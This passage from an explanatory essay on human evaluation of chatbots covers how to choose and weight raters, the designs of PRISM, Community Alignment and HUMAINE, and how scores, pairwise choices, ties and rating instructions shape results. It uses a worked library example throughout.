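Matching the population is better for choosing one chatbot for everybody, but recruiting equal numbers from each group is better for finding out whether that chatbot serves later learners badly, because the matched sample's 22-point margin of error for later learners would hide almost any problem. If the library wanted broad coverage instead, it could recruit five speakers of each of 40 first languages. This might reveal faults nobody had thought of, such as a model that garbles names from one of those languages. But five people are too few to give a useful percentage for any group, and the whole sample would not resemble the people at the desk.

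A miniature also gets harder to build as the number of traits grows. Two genders, six age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 240 combinations, more than the library has raters. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, nobody can show that a sample matches a population whose makeup is unknown. The library has never recorded its visitors' first languages, so it would have to do that before it could match raters to visitors by language.

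Published studies often leave out details that readers need to judge the sample. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract such details from 1,603 papers on language technology, which described 2,667 rating or labeling tasks. The papers described recruitment for 90 percent of the tasks but reported how well the recruits knew the language for only 24 percent. Studies that evaluated models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. The model extracted the details about as reliably as human coders, but the coders did not agree very well with each other (an alpha of 0.59), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

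### Four sources of raters

For years, small pools of workers supplied most of the human feedback that developers used to train language models. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) reports that a review of 95 papers found mostly small groups that didn't necessarily represent larger populations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for some of the best-known cases. In work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 28 people, all living in the United States, gave more than 80 percent of the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had 40 contractors, and 44 percent of those who reported where they lived were in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

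*Professional annotators* work for staffing agencies or data-labeling vendors. They can learn long guidelines and stay with a project for months, but they are expensive. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a project in which eight annotators worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, which comes to $20,400 at the starting rate of $15 an hour. One group's pay later rose to $18 because its members worked fast and had good agreement scores. Rewarding agreement is risky if people can reasonably disagree, because a rater who learns of it has a reason to guess what the others will answer.

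A vendor's staff may also come from only a few places. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, 56 percent of the annotators came from India and 24 percent from Nigeria, with the rest from Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The vendor looked mainly for people with university degrees, and many had studied engineering. These annotators are well qualified to check whether a program has completed a task, but their preferences are a weaker guide to those of computer users in general, since none came from Europe, North America or East Asia.

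*Paid online panels*, such as Prolific, are websites where people take part in studies for money. They provide ratings quickly and cheaply. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of whether explanations by language models change people's judgments, spent $1,000 in total on human ratings. It accepted only people in the United States whose main language was English, who had a university degree and no literacy difficulties, and whose past clients had approved at least 99 percent of their tasks. Someone with one rejection in 50 tasks would be excluded. If some clients reject answers for being unusual, the approval requirement excludes dissenters as well as careless workers.

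A *stratified sample* fixes in advance how many people to recruit from each group, and in a census-matched sample those numbers follow the census. In 2023, Prolific offered such samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with a minimum of 300 people. Participants still come from Prolific's panel, so matching corrects the number of older participants but doesn't make them typical of older people. If places for people over 65 fill too slowly, Prolific reassigns those places to other groups.

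*Visitors to a public site* such as Arena vote without pay, but they choose whether and how often to vote. Kirk and colleagues note that many early voters found Arena through a website for AI developers and may already have had a favorite model. Arena's published votes don't include the voters' age or country, so an analyst can't correct for an unbalanced mix of voters afterwards.

For some languages, volunteers may be the only large pool of raters available. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages spoken in Namibia. Five to ten native speakers from the community of Ongiini users would rate each translation, instead of one or two academics. Because regular users may prefer the style they are used to, the plan would hide which system produced each translation, add translations of known quality to catch unreliable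 raters, and report how many raters use Ongiini regularly.

### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues set a pattern for later work with PRISM, a dataset that links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. In November and December 2023, 1,500 people recruited through Prolific filled in a survey about their background, their use of language models and the behavior they wanted from these models. They also described in their own words how an AI should behave and what they valued in life. Of these, 1,396 then talked with language models.

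The instructions asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. The participant typed an opening prompt, and up to four of the study's 21 models replied. The participant then rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The study produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

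For the United Kingdom and the United States, Kirk and colleagues ordered samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they set up separate studies for individual countries and capped the number of participants in each, because Prolific's panel was so uneven. More than two thirds of the eligible people on Prolific lived in the UK or the US, and all 6,584 eligible people in Africa lived in South Africa. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the whole sample cost about £14,850, or roughly £10 a person.

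PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and descriptions of the dataset cite one number or the other. Residence is the better measure of coverage, and no participant lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil. Sixty-five percent of the sample was White and 59 percent had a university degree. The sample still covers a much wider range of people than earlier datasets did, but a narrower range than "75 countries" suggests.

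Some of the limits came from the conditions for taking part. Participants had to be fluent in English, which in many countries favors people with more schooling, and 99 percent of the text is in English. The later Community Alignment dataset also covers other languages. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who only have a phone. The consent form warned that models might produce harmful text and that the researchers would publish the conversations without names. People with unpopular opinions may have declined or chosen safer prompts, but it's impossible to tell from the data how many did.

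Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into wins and losses between models and used those to rank the models. Cohere's Command did well throughout, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, was not near the top. In MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, an engineer at the organization that hosted the conversations called it "very surprising" that participants rated GPT-4 below much smaller models such as Zephyr-7B.

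To compare PRISM's results with Arena's, Kirk and colleagues took the 14 models that appeared in both datasets and sampled from each dataset the same number of votes for every pair of models. OpenAI's models still did significantly worse in PRISM, and Zephyr-7B did significantly better. The raters differed, but so did their prompts, since Arena's voters asked about code while PRISM's instructions steered people toward religion, abortion and war. The incentives also differed, because PRISM participants had to keep talking to the model they rated highest, and some may have picked the one they expected to give them a more entertaining argument.

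Refusals scored about 9 points lower than other replies, and each additional 100 characters was associated with almost 3 more points. Kirk and colleagues had told all the models to stay under 50 words, but replies averaged 89, and Command's were longer than most. Models that followed the instruction were therefore at a disadvantage. Still, length, refusals and the other features the researchers tested accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in scores.

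The paper also reports that when at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that they disliked refusals, because if one of four replies is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75 percent of the time. The figure would show a dislike of refusals only if several models often refused at once.

### Different people or different topics

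The models' ranking also changed with participants' region of birth. Mistral-7B rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only people born in Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven among people born in Asia. But these groups were small. Only 60 participants were born in Asia outside the Middle East, and of the 118 born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa.

Even with larger groups, such differences would be hard to interpret, because the participants wrote their own prompts. Suppose that in every region, 70 percent of people prefer model A to model B on controversial questions, and 40 percent do on everyday questions. One region asks controversial questions 80 percent of the time, and another asks them 20 percent of the time. A then gets 64 percent of the votes in the first region and 46 percent in the second, so the regions favor different models even though their tastes are the same.

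Both conditions in this example hold in PRISM. Zephyr-7B ranked high on controversial topics and much lower in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. People also chose different topics. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and participants from nearly every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested 638 such links between topics and personal traits, adjusting for the type of conversation, and found 73 significant at the 1 percent level, compared with the six or so expected by chance.

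They tried several ways to separate people's preferences from the topics they discussed. For the rankings, they used a subset of 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of unguided, values and controversial conversations. This keeps the share of controversial conversations equal across regions, but the topics can still differ, such as gun laws in one country and Scottish independence in another. They also compared men's and women's scores for the same model on the same topic. Differences remained, although many comparisons involved only a few people.

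The study came closest to a controlled experiment by chance, in 40 cases where two or more people typed the same prompt and received exactly the same reply. Their scores differed by an average of 35 points. For example, eight people who wrote "hello" and received the same offer of help gave it scores from 21 to 100. In 44 other cases, one person received identical replies from different models, and those scores differed by only 6 points on average. So people do judge the same text differently. However, the second comparison overstates how consistent raters are, because they usually saw the identical replies on the same screen. Some of the 35-point difference may also come from people using the rating slider differently, and neither comparison shows that the differences follow region, age or gender.

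Topics may explain a good part of the regional differences in PRISM, but we can't tell from the data how much. A crossed design like the one in DICES would remove the problem, but Kirk and colleagues deliberately let people choose their topics because they wanted to learn what different people bring to a language model. Whether topic is a nuisance depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Someone choosing a model for users in South Africa wants to know how well it handles the questions South Africans ask, so the result should reflect their choice of topics.

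Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, found the model that those 100 rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that Americans as a whole liked less than the models chosen by mixed groups. Groups of 100 White people chose models that the whole sample liked slightly more than the mixed groups' choices, but that people who weren't White liked less. A sample can choose a model that people like on average but a minority doesn't, which is the main argument for recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have chosen differently because they had talked with the models about different things.

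### Weighting the answers

When the mix of people in a sample doesn't match the population, an analyst can adjust for the mismatch after collecting the data. *Post-stratification*, a standard survey method, weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies it to people who label text, and HUMAINE, a large study of people's preferences among language models, also uses it.

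Suppose the library has 100 raters, of whom 70 are young, while only 40 percent of desk users are.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Prefer model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 60% |
| Older | 30% | 60% | 2.00 | 40% |

In the raw count, model A gets 42 votes from younger raters and 12 from older ones, so it wins with 54 percent. After weighting, each group's votes for A count as 24, so A loses with 48 percent.

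PAIR weights raters by duplicating their records, so that software that can't handle weights can still use the data. In this example, an analyst could include every younger rater twice and every older rater seven times. That gives 350 records, 40 percent of them from younger people. The copies add no new information, so a confidence interval that treats the records as 350 separate people would be much too narrow.

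Weighting makes an estimate less precise because it relies more on fewer people. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 70, so the 100 weighted raters give an estimate about as precise as 70 raters with the right mix of ages would. The margin of error around the 48 percent is about 11 points. The library has too few raters to establish a winner, with or without weighting. It would need about 3,300 raters with the same mix of ages as the current 100 for 48 percent to be a clear defeat for A.

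That loss of precision is worth accepting only if the groups' answers differ. If younger and older raters liked A equally, weighting would make the estimate less certain without changing it.

### What weights can't repair

If a sample includes nobody from a group, weighting can't make up for their absence, and the formula divides by zero. Analysts usually merge the empty group with a similar one, which assumes that people in both groups would have answered alike. For PRISM, that would mean assuming that people who aren't fluent in English would have answered like people who are.

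Matching a sample to the census on several traits at once can leave some groups with almost no one, as happened in PRISM. Its census samples were uneven to begin with, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and their places went to other people before they returned. Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this by keeping only as many people of each combination of age, gender and ethnicity as needed to match the census. There were no Asian women aged 45 to 54, and the target for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 of a person. The American sample shrank from 297 usable participants to 230, and some groups were still off by about 7 percentage points. The smaller sample was also more likely to be unusual in income, education or politics, which the census matching didn't cover.

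Keeping every rater and weighting their answers avoids that waste, but a few people can then decide the result. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population and only 2 of 100 raters belong to it, each of the two has a weight of 5. If one of them changes their answer, the total moves by 5 percentage points, almost the entire gap between 54 and 48 percent in the library's example. Analysts often cap large weights for this reason. The estimate then varies less from sample to sample, but the group is again underrepresented.

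The most serious problem is that people who join panels may differ from others of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Suppose only one in ten of the library's older users would ever sign up for a panel. Of those, 40 percent prefer A, as in the table, compared with 55 percent of the rest. Then 53.5 percent of all older users prefer A, and so do 56 percent of all desk users. The weighted result of 48 percent wrongly puts A below half, and the raw 54 percent was closer by luck. Weighting increased the error because it gave more influence to the older people on the panel, who were unlike most older users.

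Nothing in a sample would reveal whether people who enjoy chatbots were more likely to join, and the same selection can happen again each time researchers return to a panel. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 PRISM participants for a second study after two years, at £12 an hour. They were 38 percent of those who had originally talked with the models. If people who enjoy chatbots were more likely to come back, the second sample would be too favorable to chatbots even if its ages and countries matched the first exactly.

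The library has an advantage over a panel because its target population comes to the desk. It could invite every tenth visitor over several weeks, including evenings, and let people answer in the language they prefer. Some would still decline, but the library could record how many did and whether they were mostly people in a hurry.

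## What raters are shown and what they are asked

Suppose the library follows this plan and its raters include both religious and nonreligious visitors. They see a message from the log, "My father died and I'd like something to read", with two replies. One recommends a widow's memoir and the other a psychologist's guide to grief. Most visitors pick the memoir. Some of them would have much preferred a book of prayers and others would have hated one, but neither reply offers one, so their votes look the same and would still look the same with another thousand raters.

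Careful recruitment can't solve this problem, because it doesn't change the options people vote on. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a dataset can have diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions.

### When the replies are too similar

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots offer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four replies to each.

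Three of the four replies expressed different values. For 70 percent of the requests, they differed along one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. One reply was at each end of the scale and one was in the middle. The fourth was the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B, a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers worked.

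A secular or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. In every country, people's average scores were spread widely around the middle, while the countries themselves hardly differed. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had an automated judge compare each reply with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expression side of both scales. Only 41 percent of people had scores in the range that the models covered. (In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.)

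The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Americans chose the default reply 61 percent of the time, and the main analysis excludes those choices, so an American's score on each scale rests on about three choices. People who picked at random among the other three replies would also have scores centered on 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. Each model's score averages about 20 requests, so it varies much less by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because it usually leaned toward secular or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four replies. When they included it, people's scores moved toward self-expression, but many people in each country still preferred survival-oriented replies.

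The finding about the models doesn't depend on the survey and matters more for collecting judgments. Researchers usually generate the replies that raters compare by running a model several times on the same prompt. The model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Averaged across the models, a set of four such replies included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values expressed.

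Getting uncommon replies by rerunning a model can take many runs. If a model gives a traditional reply 4 percent of the time, four separate runs have about a 15 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.96⁴), and it takes 23 runs to reach 60 percent. Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to favor the same kinds of reply. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also describes different models giving similar answers to open-ended questions.

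Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because a reply of one kind makes another of that kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither value.

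To measure what this gains, the researchers paired the prompts from PRISM with three sets of replies. An automated judge, standing in for a person who held a given value, chose the reply that best expressed it. They then trained models on those choices and measured how often the judge placed the trained model's reply closer to the value than the original model's. A result of 50 percent means the training made no difference. The table shows the results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with a common method called direct preference optimization.

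| Value to learn | One model, run separately | PRISM's 21 models | One model, asked for different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The deliberately different replies gave the best result in 31 of the study's 32 combinations of value, training method and model. Zhang and colleagues report win rates of around 70 to 90 percent for the models they fine-tuned this way, but individual results range from 55 to 96 percent. The same automated judge made all the choices in this test, both picking the training examples and scoring the trained models. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the replies, but it doesn't show that people would like the trained models better.

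### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used the same method to collect choices from people. Zhang and colleagues presented the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, two thirds of them in languages other than English. PRISM, counted the same way, has 27,172 comparisons. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can see how their choices differ, which is mostly impossible in PRISM.

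In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately different replies and a default one. In later rounds they wrote the prompts themselves, and all four replies were deliberately different. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

The sample is less balanced than the researchers wanted. They aimed to match the AI users in each country, but 69 percent of the Indian participants were men, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English.

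When a model writes replies to order, what counts as "diverse values" depends on the model, and the replies may differ in other ways that raters care about, such as how practical they are. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its sets from Reddit comments, so the differences at least come from what people wrote. It selects comments that vary in popularity and emotional tone and rejects near-duplicates.

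Deliberately different replies are useful for studying people's values, but not for the library's choice between models A and B, because visitors will only get replies that those models write. If both models recommend secular books to the bereaved, a vote is still a fair way to decide which model is better, but it wouldn't show that some visitors wanted something neither offers. The library could find that out by adding a third reply to some questions or by asking visitors what was missing.

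### Scores or choices

The library also has to decide how visitors will answer. Suppose one visitor scores both models' replies to four questions from 1 to 5 and always prefers the reply with the higher score. On the last question, model A's reply directs the visitor to a branch that has closed.

| Question | A's score | B's score | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a book | 4 | 3 | A |
| Booking a room | 4 | 3 | A |
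| Using the printer | 4 | 3 | A |
| Replacing a lost card | 1 | 5 | B |
| Overall | 3.25 | 3.5 | A, by 3 to 1 |

A ranks first by pairwise choices, but B ranks first by average score. Pairwise choices don't record how much better the preferred reply was, so a choice based on a wasted trip counts the same as one based on a slightly clearer sentence about the printer.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method that uses only people's choices between replies can always find the language model a developer would most prefer. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this problem, because it infers how much better one reply is from how often people choose it. Nearly everyone will choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally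 large.

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Raters reported that this took only 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing the better reply. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model was likely to do better because only it was trained on amounts, but the result shows that the amounts weren't just noise. The money was hypothetical, though, and people differ in what they can afford. Whitfill and Slocum suggest rescaling each rater's amounts to the same spread, which assumes that everyone cares equally about the quality of replies overall.

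A simpler option is to let raters say that a reply is "slightly" or "much" better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used this scale and had ten people repeat 75 comparisons three days later. They chose the same reply both times in 68 percent of cases, and the "slightly better" answers were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. That makes the test more reliable but removes the close cases, which often separate two good models.

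When raters score replies, they use the scale differently from one another and may give nearly everything a high score. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80 percent of replies scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which leaves little room to tell good replies from better ones.

Rounding ratings to whole numbers can reverse the order of two models. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows how, assuming that a rater has an exact value in mind and rounds it up. Suppose a rater thinks that two replies from model X are worth 3.1 each, and that two from model Y are worth 3.9 and 3.0. Y has the higher average, 3.45 to 3.1. After rounding up, X gets two 4s and Y gets a 4 and a 3, so X wins by 4 to 3.5. The order can reverse only when the true averages are less than one point apart, but new models are often that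 close to the ones they replace.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters about whole systems instead. Raters read several texts from each of two systems, then say how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. The two researchers tested this on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They expected larger models to write better stories and the largest to do about as well as people. Answers to the new question matched all five of the results they expected, while five-point ratings matched two. But if raters did prefer the largest model's stories to those by people, as their five-point ratings suggested, this test would count their honest answers as a failure of the method.

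### How often the two formats disagree

Bansal and colleagues compared the two formats by collecting scores from 1 to 7 for replies and choices between pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as an option. After converting the scores into choices, they found that the formats disagreed on 59 percent of 500 pairs.

That figure overstates how much the formats contradicted each other. They produced opposite winners on only 14 percent of the pairs. On another 45 percent, one format gave a winner and the other a tie, which is unsurprising because two replies can easily get the same whole-number score. Agreement was still poor, with a kappa of only 0.11. The formats agreed on 41 percent of pairs, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance given how often each answer occurred.

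Some of this disagreement would have occurred without a change of format. When four people chose between the same replies, the fourth matched the majority of the other three only 63 percent of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. But some raters' explanations suggest that the format also had an effect. In one case, raters who compared two replies chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those who scored the replies separately penalized the same reply for being dense and not following the instructions.

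The format also affected a comparison of two chatbots, one tuned on scores and the other on pairwise choices. Bansal and colleagues measured how much tuning raised each chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies directly, tuning on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and tuning on scores by 5.3. That clear lead disappeared when people scored the replies instead. The gain was then 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores, a difference too small to establish a new winner on 553 prompts.

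### What a tie means

A voter who presses "tie" may think that both replies are excellent, that both are useless, or that the question was too easy to separate them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes, 30 to 40 percent of which were ties. They had a language model rate the difficulty of 3,000 prompts and found that ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest ones. Ties were also more common on questions with an objective answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that ties were slightly rarer when it was very large.

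Arena's ratings treat a tie as evidence that two models are about equal. When Tang and colleagues ignored ties while updating the ratings, the ratings better predicted later votes, including ties. The improvement was small, with an average relative gain of about 1 percent for the Bradley-Terry version, which would raise an accuracy of 46 percent to about 46.5 percent.

Ignoring ties can exaggerate the difference between models, though. Suppose A wins 10 votes, B wins 5, and 85 are ties. Without the ties, A wins two thirds of the votes, a lead of 120 points on Arena's scale. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A has 52.5 percent and a lead of 17 points. The first figure describes how the models compare when users see a difference, and the second also accounts for how rarely they do. The library would probably care more about the second, but it should report the number of ties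 in either case.

A separate "both bad" button lets raters record that neither reply is acceptable, which they cannot do with a choice or an ordinary tie. In *PairPref* (2026), two people marked every acceptable reply to each of 400 situations instead of picking the best one. Both rejected all the replies in 20 situations, and at least one of them did so in 46. A forced choice would have produced a winner in every situation. Analysts lose this information if they merge "both bad" with "tie".

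### Several questions and written reasons

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI's answers less human-like in 93 percent of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60 percent. Which answers came out ahead therefore depended on which question the raters were asked.

Asking about several qualities separately shows where each model is better, but someone then has to decide how much each quality counts. If visitors find A friendlier and B more accurate, the library can't tell from those answers alone which model to buy. It could also ask for an overall preference to see how visitors weigh the two qualities.

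Written reasons can reveal things the researchers didn't think to ask about, such as the missing book of prayers. But they are slow to write and hard to count, and people who write easily tend to say more. Community Alignment has reasons for 44 percent of its comparisons. All are in English so that auditors could check them, which meant many Italian or Brazilian raters had to write in a second language. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends combining scores, choices and descriptions, partly because choices alone tend to favor assertive replies. For the library, a choice with "tie" and "both bad" buttons, plus a short written reason on a few questions, would probably be enough.

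### Asking for a view or applying a rule

Community Alignment told raters to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach *descriptive*, and a researcher needs it to study opinions about hate speech. A company that enforces a policy on hate speech needs the approach they call *prescriptive*, in which raters apply a rule that someone else has set.

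One experiment showed the difference between asking raters for their own opinion and asking them to apply set criteria. Sixty people, randomly divided into three groups, all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and received detailed guidelines. The third was asked the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

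| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The third group was no more consistent than the first, so asking people to apply a rule without giving them its details did little to help. Its members also tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

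Suppose 12 of 20 raters call a post hateful and 8 don't. If the question asked for their own view, the result is that about 60 percent of such people find the post hateful. If the question asked them to apply a policy, either some of them applied it wrongly or the policy doesn't cover the post clearly. The researchers should then check the post against the policy, and rewrite the policy or retrain the raters. If the instructions didn't make clear whether raters should give their own view or apply the policy, nobody can tell whether the 8 made a mistake.

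Under either approach, the reason for a disagreement can remain unclear. People asked for their own view can misread a post, and some have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real preferences from answers that people give only to complete the task, which tend to change when they are asked again. For the prescriptive approach, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. Two raters who disagree may have applied different guidelines or read the same one differently, and those problems need different fixes.

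### Testing design choices by training models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested the choice of raters, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement in one project. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five replies to prompts about gender. They used five-point scales for five qualities, including toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness. According to an extended version of the paper, the researchers made the replies differ by instructing the model to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

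Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the replies, but a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement in that figure. With an average of three raters per reply and five possible scores, even people with similar views will rarely all choose the same one.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings, and a further model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of their output. Keeping all five points lowered toxicity by 0.242, merging them into three points lowered it by 0.225, and reducing them to agree or disagree lowered it by 0.198. The treatment of disagreement mattered more:

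| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority for each reply | 0.158 |
| One rater for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | 0.039 |

By comparison, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information about safety, which majority voting suppresses.

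The amount of data explains at least part of these results. Training on every rating used 5,475 labels, while the other methods had at most one label for each of 1,761 replies. Requiring full agreement left only about 260 replies, so the poor result in the last row is unsurprising. But averaging, which also gives one label per reply, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Like a majority vote, an average doesn't show who dissented, but it does change when someone dissents. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from keeping the strength of opinion rather than from preserving minority views as such.

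The comparison of scales is similarly limited because everyone used the five-point scale. The researchers merged the points afterwards and dropped the neutral answers from the two-point version. The result therefore shows the effect of discarding detail that raters had already given, rather than how they would have answered with only two options. Each experiment also changed only one thing, so we can't tell whether, for example, majority voting affects women's ratings more than men's.

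The study's main limitation for evaluation is that it judged every design by how much it lowered toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Lower toxicity is a reasonable goal for training, but a good evaluation should report what people think. If men really find the replies less toxic, a model that accurately learned their ratings would score worse on this test. To find out which format suits an evaluation, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to different formats, have them judge the same models, and check whether the models rank in the same order.

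## Differences between groups and differences between individuals

Ali and colleagues compared women's ratings with men's because many researchers expect demographic groups to judge models differently. That expectation can mean three things. The average judgments of two groups may differ. Knowing a person's group may help predict their judgment. Or the difference between groups may change which model wins.

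Suppose half of the library's raters are younger and half are older. The table shows three possible results, and how often someone could correctly guess a rater's vote with and without knowing the rater's age.

| Younger raters who prefer A | Older raters who prefer A | Correct guesses without age | Correct guesses with age | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 50% | 52% | A among younger, B among older |
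| 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% | A in both groups |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | A among younger, B among older |

If 52 percent of one age group and 48 percent of the other vote for chatbot A, knowing someone's age barely helps to guess their vote, yet the two groups would buy different chatbots. If the shares are 90 and 60 percent, the averages are 30 points apart, but A is the best guess for everyone and wins in both groups. A study can therefore find a clear difference in averages that doesn't help to predict individual votes or affect the library's choice.

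### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, which provides the most direct evidence on whether groups favor different models. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies participants like these and so benefits if developers decide that they need demographically balanced samples. They have published the data, so others can check the results.

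The study had 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlapped, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belonged to three of them and could take part once for each.

Participants picked a topic and typed a message, and two unnamed models received it at the same time. Each later message also went to both models. After at least three turns (the median was six), participants said which model was better, or called a tie, on five questions:

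- how well it did the task and reasoned
- its communication style
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- which model was the overall winner

The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated six models on 30 aspects. Many of those ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers could not treat them as separate qualities, so they settled on four.

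Sending the same messages to both models has a drawback. If only one model's response includes a question about which city the user lives in, the user's answer will make little sense in the other conversation. Petrova and colleagues chose this design because separate conversations would diverge, and participants would then be comparing two conversations as well as two models.

The HUMAINE dataset contains 119,890 answers, with five answers per comparison, so it covers about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant. It can therefore show how groups differ on average, but it contains little information about whether any one person would make the same choice again.

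### A score for each group

HUMAINE's statistical model starts from the Bradley-Terry model and adds ties and demographic groups. Each language model gets a base score, θ, for each question. It also gets an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group, which is positive if the group likes the model more than other groups do. For a particular participant, the three adjustments that apply add up to Δu. The advantage of model A over model B is then

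η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (Δu_A − Δu_B) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The advantage determines the probability of each answer:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

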